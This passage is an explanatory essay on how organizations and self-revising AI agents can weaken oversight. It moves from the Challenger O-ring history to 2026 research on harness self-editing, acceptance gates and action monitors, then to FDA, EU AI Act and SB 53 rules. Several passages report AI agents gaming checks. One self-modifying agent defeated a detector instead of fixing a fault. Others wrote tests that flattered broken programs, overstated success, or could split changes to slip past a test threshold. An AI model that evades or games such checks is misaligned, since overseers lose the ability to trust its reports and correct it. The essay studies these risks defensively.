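A damaged ring usually still sealed, so Dalal and colleagues separately estimated the chances of the remaining steps between ring damage and joint failure. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate depends on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and the statisticians knew by then which variable to examine. But Thiokol also had physical evidence that cold impaired the seal. In a 1985 bench test, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F as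 the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

An organization that revises its rules using only incident notes can draw the wrong conclusion even when every note is accurate. Suppose 16 faults reached the invented company's customers last quarter, eight from changes that a person had reviewed and eight from changes that only an agent had reviewed. An agent that reads the 16 incident notes could report that human review makes no difference. But if people reviewed 800 changes and the agent alone reviewed 100, the fault rates are 1% and 8%. The analysis also needs to include the changes that caused no faults, with the same details recorded for each. If the company sends its riskiest changes to people, even those rates understate the benefit of human review.

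### How a lucky escape comes to look like success

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the shuttle launch decisions to Russian roulette. Each safe return seemed to show that the risk was lower than people had feared. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. People who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen tend to underestimate the danger next time.

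Two of those researchers, Dillon and Tinsley, had tested the idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Managers with near misses got about the same ratings as successful ones, and both differed significantly from managers who failed. An organization that evaluates people this way gives them little reason to investigate a narrow escape. The same bias appears outside engineering. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* describes a replication of a 1988 experiment. When a decision had turned out well, participants thought it was closer to what others would have chosen.

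In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer but did not necessarily think failure was less likely, so a reviewer who asks only for a numerical estimate might not notice the change. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes such choices to neglect of base rates, meaning that people give too much weight to the particular case and too little to the general frequency.

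A safe flight is some evidence of safety. Suppose engineers think the chance of disaster when flying with a damaged O-ring is either 5% or 30%, with both equally likely, so their overall estimate is 17.5%. One safe flight should lower it to 15.6%, and ten should lower it to about 6%. But this calculation holds only if the flights resemble one another, and Challenger's final launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it. The calculation also leaves out the damage seen on the safe flights. A ring that erodes by nearly twice the predicted maximum is evidence that the prediction is wrong, even if the backup ring holds.

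*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) uses the term "superstitious learning" for cases where experience feels instructive but people have misjudged which actions produced the result. The stronger leak test may be an example. The shuttle kept returning after NASA adopted the test, so the test could easily have looked like a success while the damage became more frequent.

People can draw lessons from success even when it is pure chance. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, volunteers guessed coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. In three experiments, those who had been lucky took bigger risks. Coin tosses involve no skill, so they had learned nothing useful from their success. At work, success usually reflects both skill and luck, which makes the mistake harder to detect.

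### Options that nobody tries again

Learning from results can also go wrong because the results determine which options people keep trying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. People who avoid whatever went badly at first never find out whether they were just unlucky. If they overrate an option instead, they keep using it and eventually discover the mistake.

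Suppose the invented company tries out new checklist items and drops any item if fewer than three of its first five objections are valid. A good item, whose objections are valid 60% of the time, will fail this trial about 32% of the time. A poor item, whose objections are valid 40% of the time, will pass equally often. The company can still find out that an item it kept is poor, because the item keeps producing objections. But a good item that was dropped produces no more objections, so its bad record becomes permanent. Bugbot disables rules after consistently negative signals, which could have the same effect if it doesn't test those rules again.

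A longer trial reduces the error but doesn't remove the asymmetry. Continuing to use the disliked option, but less often, doesn't help either. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to cases where a low estimate leads people to take fewer samples instead of none.

The hot stove effect can loosen or tighten oversight, depending on whether the organization stopped using a check or a permission. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organizations so often seem averse to risk and change. If an agent deletes the wrong file in its first week and the company withdraws its permission to delete, the company won't learn whether a later model would use the permission safely.

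### Learning from disaster

Organizations can learn well when a failure is too large to explain away. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of the orbital launch industry, found that organizations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. NASA had reacted more strongly as the damage grew more serious. The soot of January 1985 led Thiokol to run its bench tests, and in June the discovery of a failed ring led to the launch constraint and a task force.

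After Challenger, NASA stopped flying the shuttle for more than two and a half years, redesigned the joint, and developed a new way to rank the shuttle's critical parts by risk. A National Academies committee called the ranking method a significant step forward but had some concerns. NASA did not apply the lessons to every part of the shuttle. Foam had struck the vehicle on many flights without destroying it, and NASA came to treat those strikes as normal too, until one led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Vaughan saw the same process in both accidents.

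Learning from disasters requires serious harm to happen first, and it may work poorly for small changes to process rules. A double charge traced to a relaxed checklist item would get attention, but a slow fall in the share of errors caught might never produce a single event large enough to start an investigation.

### What agents share with NASA, and what they need not

Agents that learn from records share NASA's main difficulty, which is that most of the outcomes they read about are good. The experiments on memory showed that models can turn a well-received mistake into a policy. Information also gets lost on its way to whoever makes the decision. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis for Marshall that named cold as a concern was cut to a single page for the top review, and that page did not mention temperature. An agent that summarizes a month of incident notes for a manager could likewise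 omit the one condition that matters.

NASA's staff grew used to the damage over years, while an agent that starts each session afresh might treat the loss of 0.171 inches from a ring as alarming. But the agent judges what is normal from the files it loads. If those files give only the current limit, it has no way to find out that the original limit was zero. Some people at NASA did remember, including Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had called the joint unacceptable in 1977 and was still disputing Thiokol's figures in 1984. To benefit from an agent's lack of familiarity, a company would have to show it the first version of a rule along with the latest one.

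Agents can also make better use of near misses than people usually do. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that simulation data that better combined near misses with failures improved the safety performance of self-driving software by 90%. Researchers can measure how close two cars came to colliding, but code review rarely has such a measure. Someone would first have to decide what counts as a near miss, such as a fault that four checks missed and the fifth caught.

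The invented company's greatest advantage over NASA, which could not fly the January 1985 mission again at a different temperature, is that it can repeat old cases. It can run a retired checklist item on last year's changes overnight, as long as it kept those changes and knows which ones later proved faulty. This would correct much of the hot stove effect, because an item dropped after five unlucky objections would be tested on several hundred more changes.

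Old cases still cover only conditions that have already occurred. None of the 23 flights launched at a temperature near 31°F. If people have approved every release of payment code so far, the company has no cases that show what happens when agents release it alone.

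## Testing an agent-written change before adopting it

A company that can rerun old cases can also use them to test a new rule, as Wahi's production system did after every edit. In 2026 several research groups published more formal procedures, which differ mainly in what they compare a change with and how much evidence they require.

### A model that edits its own harness

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models improve their own harnesses using records of their failures. The model and the evaluator, which decides whether an attempt at a task passes, stayed the same. The researchers split the tasks into a held-in set, whose results the model could study, and a held-out set, which it never saw.

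In each round, the model attempts the held-in tasks under its current harness. The system groups failures that the evaluator rejected for the same reason and that resulted from the same behaviour, so the model looks for recurring weaknesses instead of reacting to one unlucky run. The model then drafts several different edits, each addressing a single weakness. For each edit, it records the failures to be fixed, the part of the harness that changes, the expected effect and what might break. The system runs every edited harness on both sets of tasks.

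Let *a* be the change in the number of passes on the held-in tasks and *b* the change on the held-out tasks. The system accepts an edit only if

*a* ≥ 0, *b* ≥ 0 and *a* + *b* > 0.

An edit must not lose passes on either set and must gain at least one pass overall. The system therefore rejects an edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other. It merges accepted edits into the next harness and logs the rejected ones.

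Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and in all nine combinations the final harness beat the starting one on both sets. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Two of its three retained edits were instructions to create the required output file early and to change its approach after 50 tool messages. The gains varied a lot. MiniMax's improvement amounts to nine more passes in 42 attempts, two at each of 21 held-out tasks, while GLM-5's held-out gain on software repair was one extra pass in 66.

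### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

For a company whose agents revise process rules, the fixed evaluator is the most valuable part of this design, because the model can't raise its score by changing how it is graded. Small edits with a written purpose also help a person find and reverse the edit that caused a problem. Shah and Kathrotia state more broadly that a harness that can change should never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. An agent may still evade an evaluator it can't edit. The self-modifying agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) produced a change that defeated a detector instead of fixing the fault.

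Results are much worse when agents also write the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that play Atari games and the tests for judging them, then revise both over ten rounds. GPT-5.5 ended with perfect scores on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost by 21 points, the worst possible result. This can happen without cheating, because a model that misunderstands a game can easily build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

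The researchers then added a hidden audit. It compared each new version with the current one in games the agent couldn't see, rejected versions that were clearly worse, and told the agent only whether the version had passed. In Breakout, all six models tested finished with better programs than they did without the audit, and GPT-5.5's average score rose from 7.4 to 15.2. When the agents could also see the audit's scores, none did better and five did worse. Each model had only three runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, an audit this small needs no human judge or second model, and a company could keep one even if its agents write all the other tests, as Codex does in Lopopolo's project.

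### Why a held-out set wears out

Self-Harness uses the same held-out tasks in every round to decide which edits to accept. The model never sees those tasks, but the harness can still gradually overfit to them through this selection, so the final held-out score is probably a little too high.

An edit can also pass by chance. An edit with no effect will score at least as high as before on each set slightly more than half the time, so it will satisfy the acceptance rule a little more than a quarter of the time. A slightly harmful edit will pass almost as often. Merging adds another risk, because two edits that each passed alone may conflict. In the published algorithm, the merged harness becomes the next baseline without first having to beat the old one, although Zhang and colleagues report that no promoted harness did worse on either set.

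Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a simple rule that accepts any change that scores higher on the validation cases. Over 30 rounds with two models and three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate test cases. Their own gate, TRUST, requires stronger evidence and limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. It reduced the figure to 2.78%, but accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements, compared with 38% to 60% under the simple rule. Performance still rose slightly more with TRUST, by an average of 24.8 percentage points compared with 23.6, because the simple rule kept losing some of its gains.

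Self-Harness is stricter than that simple rule because an edit must hold up on two sets, so its error rate may well be lower, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, and more rounds create more chances for this to happen, even if every round uses new test cases. Reusing the same cases makes the problem worse because later proposals adapt to earlier results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called REUSE, which tells the agent only which proposal, if any, was accepted. This limits how much the agent can learn about the test cases. The number of possible sequences of decisions is also finite, so the researchers can set a standard of evidence strict enough to cover all of them.

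In a test of REUSE, a model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no such changes. With 2,000 test cases, REUSE accepted about three changes per run and a rule that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted 13, but they ended up with nearly the same performance. Accepting fewer changes is also useful for process rules, because a person can examine three changes more carefully than 13.

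A company can also mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a better harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) revised harnesses for three models using a different method, which had no access to the benchmark's tests. The revised harnesses had an average pass rate of 67.4%, slightly below the original harness's 68.2%. When each model instead tried five times with the original harness and chose its best answer, the average was 72.3%. Self-Harness's pass rates come from single attempts, so extra attempts at the final test can't explain its gains. But Wang and colleagues also found that revised harnesses transferred poorly to new tasks, so a company should set aside some cases that it never uses to decide whether to accept an edit.

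### Passing more tasks while catching less

A larger problem for oversight is that Self-Harness judges changes by whether the agent completes tasks. The model can edit its instructions for checking work, and the acceptance rule would let it delete one of those instructions if no pass count fell and at least one happened to rise. Gloaguen's experiment with the section on running tests had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes need a stronger check than pass rates.

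To protect scrutiny, the company would have to measure it directly by comparing the catch rates and false-alarm rates of the old and new checklists.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE) that could include such a measure. EGE distinguishes what a change should improve from what it must preserve. For item 7, the aim might be to reduce false alarms while preserving the catch rate. The company sets the measures and acceptable margins before it sees any results.

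The company then freezes the proposed change and tests it on cases that nobody used to write it. If someone uses the results to revise the change, the revised version needs new cases. To pass, the change must improve on the current version's main objective by a minimum amount. It must also stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference on every protected capability.

Some requirements allow no exceptions. A company might forbid any change that gives an agent new access to customer records or removes a required human approval. If a proposed rule halves the false alarms but breaks one of these requirements, EGE rejects it regardless of its score. Lonkar advises against relying on a learned classifier alone to enforce such requirements. A change that passes every check gets a limited trial in real use before the company adopts it permanently. If the trial goes badly, the company can restore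 the old rule, but it can't undo a payment an agent has already sent.

### Checking the evaluator again for each change

EGE also tests whether the evaluator scores the particular change accurately. An evaluator that was accurate for the old version may overrate the new one if the change alters the style of the output, as happened when Wahi's optimizer filled explanations with standard terms. So the company scores a second fresh sample with both the usual evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as human reviewers who don't know which version they are reading. The gap between the two shows how much the evaluator overrates the change, and EGE subtracts a cautious estimate of that gap from the result.

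Lonkar tested EGE only in simulation. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful. When the evaluator strongly overrated the changes, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, and EGE accepted none. With samples of 5,000 cases, though, EGE accepted only 53% to 76% of the good changes. In a further test, the evaluator overrated changes more in the main sample than in the calibration cases, and EGE accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns.

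Lonkar chose the size of every effect in these simulations. The simulations illustrate how calibration works and fails, but a trial with real agents would be needed to show whether a company can find calibration cases that are representative enough.

### Comparing with the first version or the last

EGE protects against oversight drift mainly by comparing each change with a fixed reference. Suppose a review process catches 90% of problems, and the company accepts any change that lowers the catch rate by no more than two percentage points compared with the previous version. After 20 changes, the catch rate could fall to 90 − 20 × 2 = 50%, even though every change passed. If the company instead compares each change with the original version, the catch rate stays at 88% or above however many changes it adopts, provided the measurements are accurate.

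Drug researchers call the same problem "biocreep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a small tolerance. As Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, a slightly inferior drug can become the standard for the next trial, so effectiveness declines over several generations of drugs. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the trials that originally compared the older drug with a placebo.

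Self-Harness, TRUST and Guo's hidden audit all compare a change with the current version. In its experiments, TRUST used a tolerance of ten percentage points, which could in principle allow a large decline. Over 30 rounds, however, the average worst decline during a run was at most 0.27 points in any setting. REUSE is less exposed to the risk of decline because it requires evidence that each change is an improvement.

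Software written by people can also perform worse than an earlier version. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of harness releases, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved peaked early, at about 39%, and never returned to that level. Comparing each release with the best earlier one would have shown this. A company can use provenance labels to see who wrote each change, but it needs a comparison like this to see the changes' combined effect.

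A reference can become outdated, for example when the company replaces its payment system. Lonkar would allow a new reference only after a "bridge test" that compares it with the old one and has its own tolerance. These tolerances add up, so if the company changes its reference four times and allows a loss of one point each time, the lowest permitted catch rate is 90 − 4 − 2 = 84%. This sum works only if the company keeps the same measure and mix of cases throughout.

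An old reference can also be too easy to match. If a better model raises the catch rate to 96%, later changes could lower it to 88% again without failing the comparison. The company should raise the reference after a confirmed improvement, which the bridge test permits.

### How many cases a test needs

A tolerance of two points means little if the test can't detect a loss of that size. Suppose the company runs the old and new checklists on the same changes, each with a known problem. For each change, the difference is 1 if only the new checklist catches the problem, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. To measure the average difference to within *t*, with a chance of at most *α* that the true value is worse than that, the company needs

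*n* = 2 ln(1/*α*) / *t*²

cases. For five percentage points at 95% confidence, *t* and *α* are both 0.05, so *n* = 2 × 2.996 / 0.0025, or about 2,400. The invented company has about 100 changes with a real problem each month, and the table shows how long it would take to collect enough of them, even if it knew about every one.

| Precision | Cases needed | Time at 100 problems a month |
|---|---|---|
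| 10 points | 600 | 6 months |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 2 years |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 12.5 years |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 50 years |

To enforce the promised floor of 88%, the company would therefore need about 15,000 cases, and the new checklist would have to do at least as well on them as the old one. If the company tested only 2,400 cases and measured no difference, it could rule out only a loss of more than five percentage points.

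Few companies could run the full EGE procedure as written, because it needs far more cases. In Lonkar's planning example, with three measures and a ten-point margin, the first change requires 84,564 cases for each measure, most of them to calibrate the evaluator. The hundredth requires 231,929 for each measure, because EGE spreads a fixed 5% risk of error over all the changes the company will ever test and gives each later change a smaller share.

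The company can use fewer cases than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because the inequality allows for the largest possible variation in results, and two versions of a checklist usually agree. The analysis of REUSE shows that the number of cases needed falls roughly in proportion to the share on which the versions disagree. If the two checklists disagree on a fifth of the cases, about 480 would be enough for a precision of five points. The company can also skip testing code changes that the edit can't affect. For example, narrowing item 7 makes no difference to code that has nothing to do with payments, so the company can record a difference of zero for those cases without running them. Planted faults would supply more cases, though Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audit found them easier to catch than real ones.

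None of this helps much with rare, serious faults. Suppose one problem in 1,000 would expose customer data. A sample of 2,400 problems would contain two or three of these problems on average, and about 9% of such samples would contain none. If the new checklist missed every one, its overall catch rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for the test to detect. Lonkar warns that an average score can hide a catastrophic event in this way, and recommends separate limits for such events.

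The company would have to test for data exposure separately. If the new checklist caught all 300 examples of exposed data in a test, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the company can't produce that many realistic examples, it can make the check for exposed data mandatory, so that no proposal may narrow or remove it because average results improve.

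### When existing logs are enough

New tests cost money, and a live trial exposes customers to the risk being tested, so a company will want to use the logs it already has. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines when logs can justify a change to an agent whose actions pass through a gate. A monitor scores the risk of each action, and the score determines whether the gate lets the action run. The method replays each logged session under the proposed gate, up to the first action that this gate would treat differently from the old one.

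Suppose a session has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the current gate lets all of them run. A new gate with a limit of 0.98 would also let them all run, so the logged result would still hold. A gate that ends the session at any score above 0.94 would stop it at the third action. The log shows everything that happened before the stop, so the company only has to decide how to count a stopped session, for example as a failed task. But if the gate refuses the third action and lets the agent try something else, the log can't show what the agent would do next, because no agent in the log ever received a refusal.

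The log also has to record when any harm occurred. In this session, the stricter gate would act too late to prevent harm at the second action but would prevent harm at the fourth. In a test with 300 sessions, the researchers used records of harm at each step to certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% under a stopping gate. Without the timing, the lowest upper limit they could certify was 15.9%.

The researchers then tested two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent continue. They defined harm as breaking a rule of the test environment, and a gate could pass only if it kept the harm rate to 25% or less. From the logs of 7,200 sessions, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second. Because both ranges included the 25% limit, the logs weren't enough to decide on either gate. So they restored saved copies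 of the environment from just before the blocked actions and reran only the rest of those sessions. The reruns gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% found in live runs. The reruns and the live runs both led to rejecting the first gate and approving the second. The reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide.

Someone who read the logs more simply, treating every refusal as the end of the session, would have estimated a harm rate of 24.45% for the first gate and wrongly approved it.

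Logs are most useful for judging a stricter rule that stops the work, and least useful for judging a looser one, which is the kind that could weaken oversight. If the company narrows item 7, its logs show which objections would disappear. They don't show what would have happened to those changes without an objection, because the coding agent often responded to objections by adding a test. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting logs under the most permissive rule that is still safe, since those logs can then help judge stricter ones. A new model also requires new runs. When the researchers gave a newer model the inputs from 99 logged sessions, it reproduced none of them.

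The experiments used one family of openly available models, mostly in a test environment for command-line work, and the agents weren't trying to evade the gate. The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't adjust its behaviour in advance. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than the replayed logs had predicted. A coding agent that reads the revised item 7 might adjust too. It could split a 120-line change to the payment code into three 40-line changes, each too short to require a test, and the old logs would contain no example of this.

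## What the law requires when an approved process changes

A company can usually choose how to test changes to its own rules, or skip testing, but the law limits that freedom for a few kinds of AI. In the US, the maker of an AI medical device can get advance permission for planned changes. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially changes a high-risk system, although the main requirements don't apply until December 2027 or later. California's SB 53 lets the largest AI developers revise their safety frameworks without permission, but they must publish and justify important revisions.

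The invented company's checklist probably falls outside all three laws. A coding agent isn't a medical device, writing payment software isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the company doesn't train the most powerful models.

### Permission in advance

Device makers generally need to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they significantly modify a device, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. An alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorize planned changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 515C is binding, unlike the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*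 (2025), which sets out what the agency expects a plan to contain.

Suppose a company makes software that checks brain scans for bleeding. Its plan describes each intended change, such as retraining the software to work with images from new scanners. A test protocol specifies where the data will come from, how the company will retrain the software, which tests an update must pass and how it will reach hospitals. The plan also includes an impact assessment, which compares the changed device with the unchanged one. The assessment covers the combined effect of all the planned changes as well, and this helps guard against oversight drift.

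The company can release an update that follows the plan without a new submission. The plan wouldn't cover an update that the company tested in a way the plan doesn't describe, or one that makes the software also detect tumours, because that is a new purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance has a flowchart and examples to help makers decide when they still need a submission. Changing the plan normally requires a new submission too, so the company can't simply lower the pass mark after an update misses it.

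Section 515C also limits which version of a device can be used as a comparison. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorized. This helps prevent gradual decline, or biocreep, but decline can still occur across a series of new devices because each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next.

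### When the EU requires a new assessment

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI for hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

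The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. This resembles the FDA's plans, but for most of the uses on the Act's list, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without an outside body, so a provider can in effect approve its own plan. CERRE points out that providers can also choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one leaves room for more changes later.

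It is unclear which changes require a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change must actually affect compliance or the intended purpose. Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, so a company could argue for the narrower test. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

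Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, override its results and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to review every result.

For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. For example, hiring software that learns from the performance of the people a company hires gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done. If it wrongly rejects older applicants, its new data will not correct the mistake.

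It is unclear whether Article 15(4) applies to agents that revise process rules. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that rewrites its own rule file fits that description, but an agent whose proposals need a manager's approval fits it less well. The article's phrase "biased outputs" might also exclude the overstated success reports that Yang and colleagues found, unless a court read it broadly.

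The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main high-risk rules. Articles 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Their text did not change. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so that article seems to have applied since August 2026. It has little practical effect so far because the requirements that providers must assess don't apply yet.

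Even when they are, a system could become less safe without any substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarms afterwards, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. The European Commission's *Recital 155* recommends that providers' monitoring include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but this would detect the problem only after the change.

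### Publication afterwards

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, takes a lighter approach. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places most duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

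The developer can make a "material modification" to the framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

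An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Other amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the operational measures that Carlucci and colleagues want developers to give an auditor.

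### Dropping a review step

Suppose an agent analyses six months of logs, finds that a review step rarely changes anything and proposes dropping it, and a manager approves. The three laws cover different companies, so the table uses a different version of this case for each law, with invented numbers.

| | Brain-scan software (FDA) | Hiring software (EU, from December 2027) | AI developer (SB 53) |
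|---|---|---|---|
| Step dropped | A second radiologist checks the labels on test scans | A recruiter reads every application the software rejects | An engineer reviews agents' changes to the monitoring software |
| Six months of logs | 20 of 1,000 labels corrected | 12 of 4,000 rejections reversed | 3 of 5,000 changes blocked |
| Does the law cover the change? | Yes, if the authorized plan includes the step | Yes, if the change affects compliance and the initial assessment did not plan for it | Yes, if the framework includes the step and dropping it is material |
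| Who must know? | The FDA, before the maker releases updates tested the new way | Whoever is responsible for the new assessment, but no outside body | The public, within 30 days |
| What evidence? | Data showing that the new procedure still keeps updates safe and effective | A new assessment showing that the system still meets the requirements | A written justification |

The FDA case is the clearest. If the plan requires two radiologists, a maker that uses only one is no longer following it, even if the manager approved the change. If the plan doesn't mention the second radiologist, the maker may be able to drop the step without a new submission, but it would still have to follow the FDA's quality rules. The logs also give weak support for the change, because without the second radiologist about 2% of the labels would have been wrong, which could hide a one-point fall in the software's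 accuracy.

In the hiring case, the answer depends on what oversight remains. CERRE lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may affect compliance, but that is an interpretation, not part of the Act. If recruiters still read a sample of rejections and can reverse any of them, the employer could argue that people still oversee the software effectively. That argument would be much weaker if nobody read the rejections. At the rate in the logs, about 24 people a year would stay rejected when a recruiter would otherwise have reversed the decision. That figure excludes wrong rejections that the recruiter also missed.

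An employer that only uses the software must also follow the provider's instructions under Article 26. If these call for a recruiter to read every rejection, dropping that step breaks the rules even if it isn't a substantial modification. If the change is substantial, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and must carry out the new assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider normally has to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing.

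Under SB 53, whether a change is material depends largely on how the developer worded its framework. If the developer promised that an engineer will review every change to the monitoring software, dropping the review is probably material. If it promised only "appropriate human oversight", it could say that nothing in the framework has changed. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Even for a material change, the justification could consist of the agent's own analysis, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to disclose this. The summary the developer sends to the state might mention the change, but only if its assessment of internal use covers it.

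### Whether to require approval first

The case for prior approval is strongest when a company removes a check, because the evidence of a mistake, such as the recruiter's reversals, may disappear with it. Publishing the change afterwards helps only if outsiders can judge it, and they don't have the developer's logs. Under SB 53, they might also learn of the change a month after it was made. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress likewise required the FAA to make some checks before delegating work.

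The main argument against prior approval is that it keeps poor rules in place. A company may know that a check is useless, or that a better one exists, and still keep the old one to avoid a new assessment. The EU's transitional rules add to this incentive. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that redesigns an old system to improve oversight could therefore lose its exemption.

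Slow approval may also lead people to work around a rule instead of changing it, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. A plan approved in advance avoids some of this delay, because once the regulator has approved the test, the company can make changes that pass it. But this works only for changes that somebody foresaw. An agent that reads six months of logs is useful partly because it may find a problem nobody expected, and the plan is unlikely to include the remedy.

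Another solution is to let changes that strengthen checks take effect sooner than changes that weaken them. The FDA already does this for the highest-risk medical devices. Under 21 CFR 814.39(d), a maker that adds a warning or a new quality test can put the change into effect once the FDA acknowledges receiving its application, without waiting for approval. An organization could likewise let agents' proposals to add a check to its process rules take effect quickly, while proposals to remove or narrow one wait for independent approval.

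This would need an exception for additions that block useful work or send reviewers more alerts than they can handle. Someone other than the proposing agent would also need to decide which kind of change each proposal is. For example, replacing the recruiter with a second AI model removes one check and adds another, so the agent could describe it as a removal or an addition.
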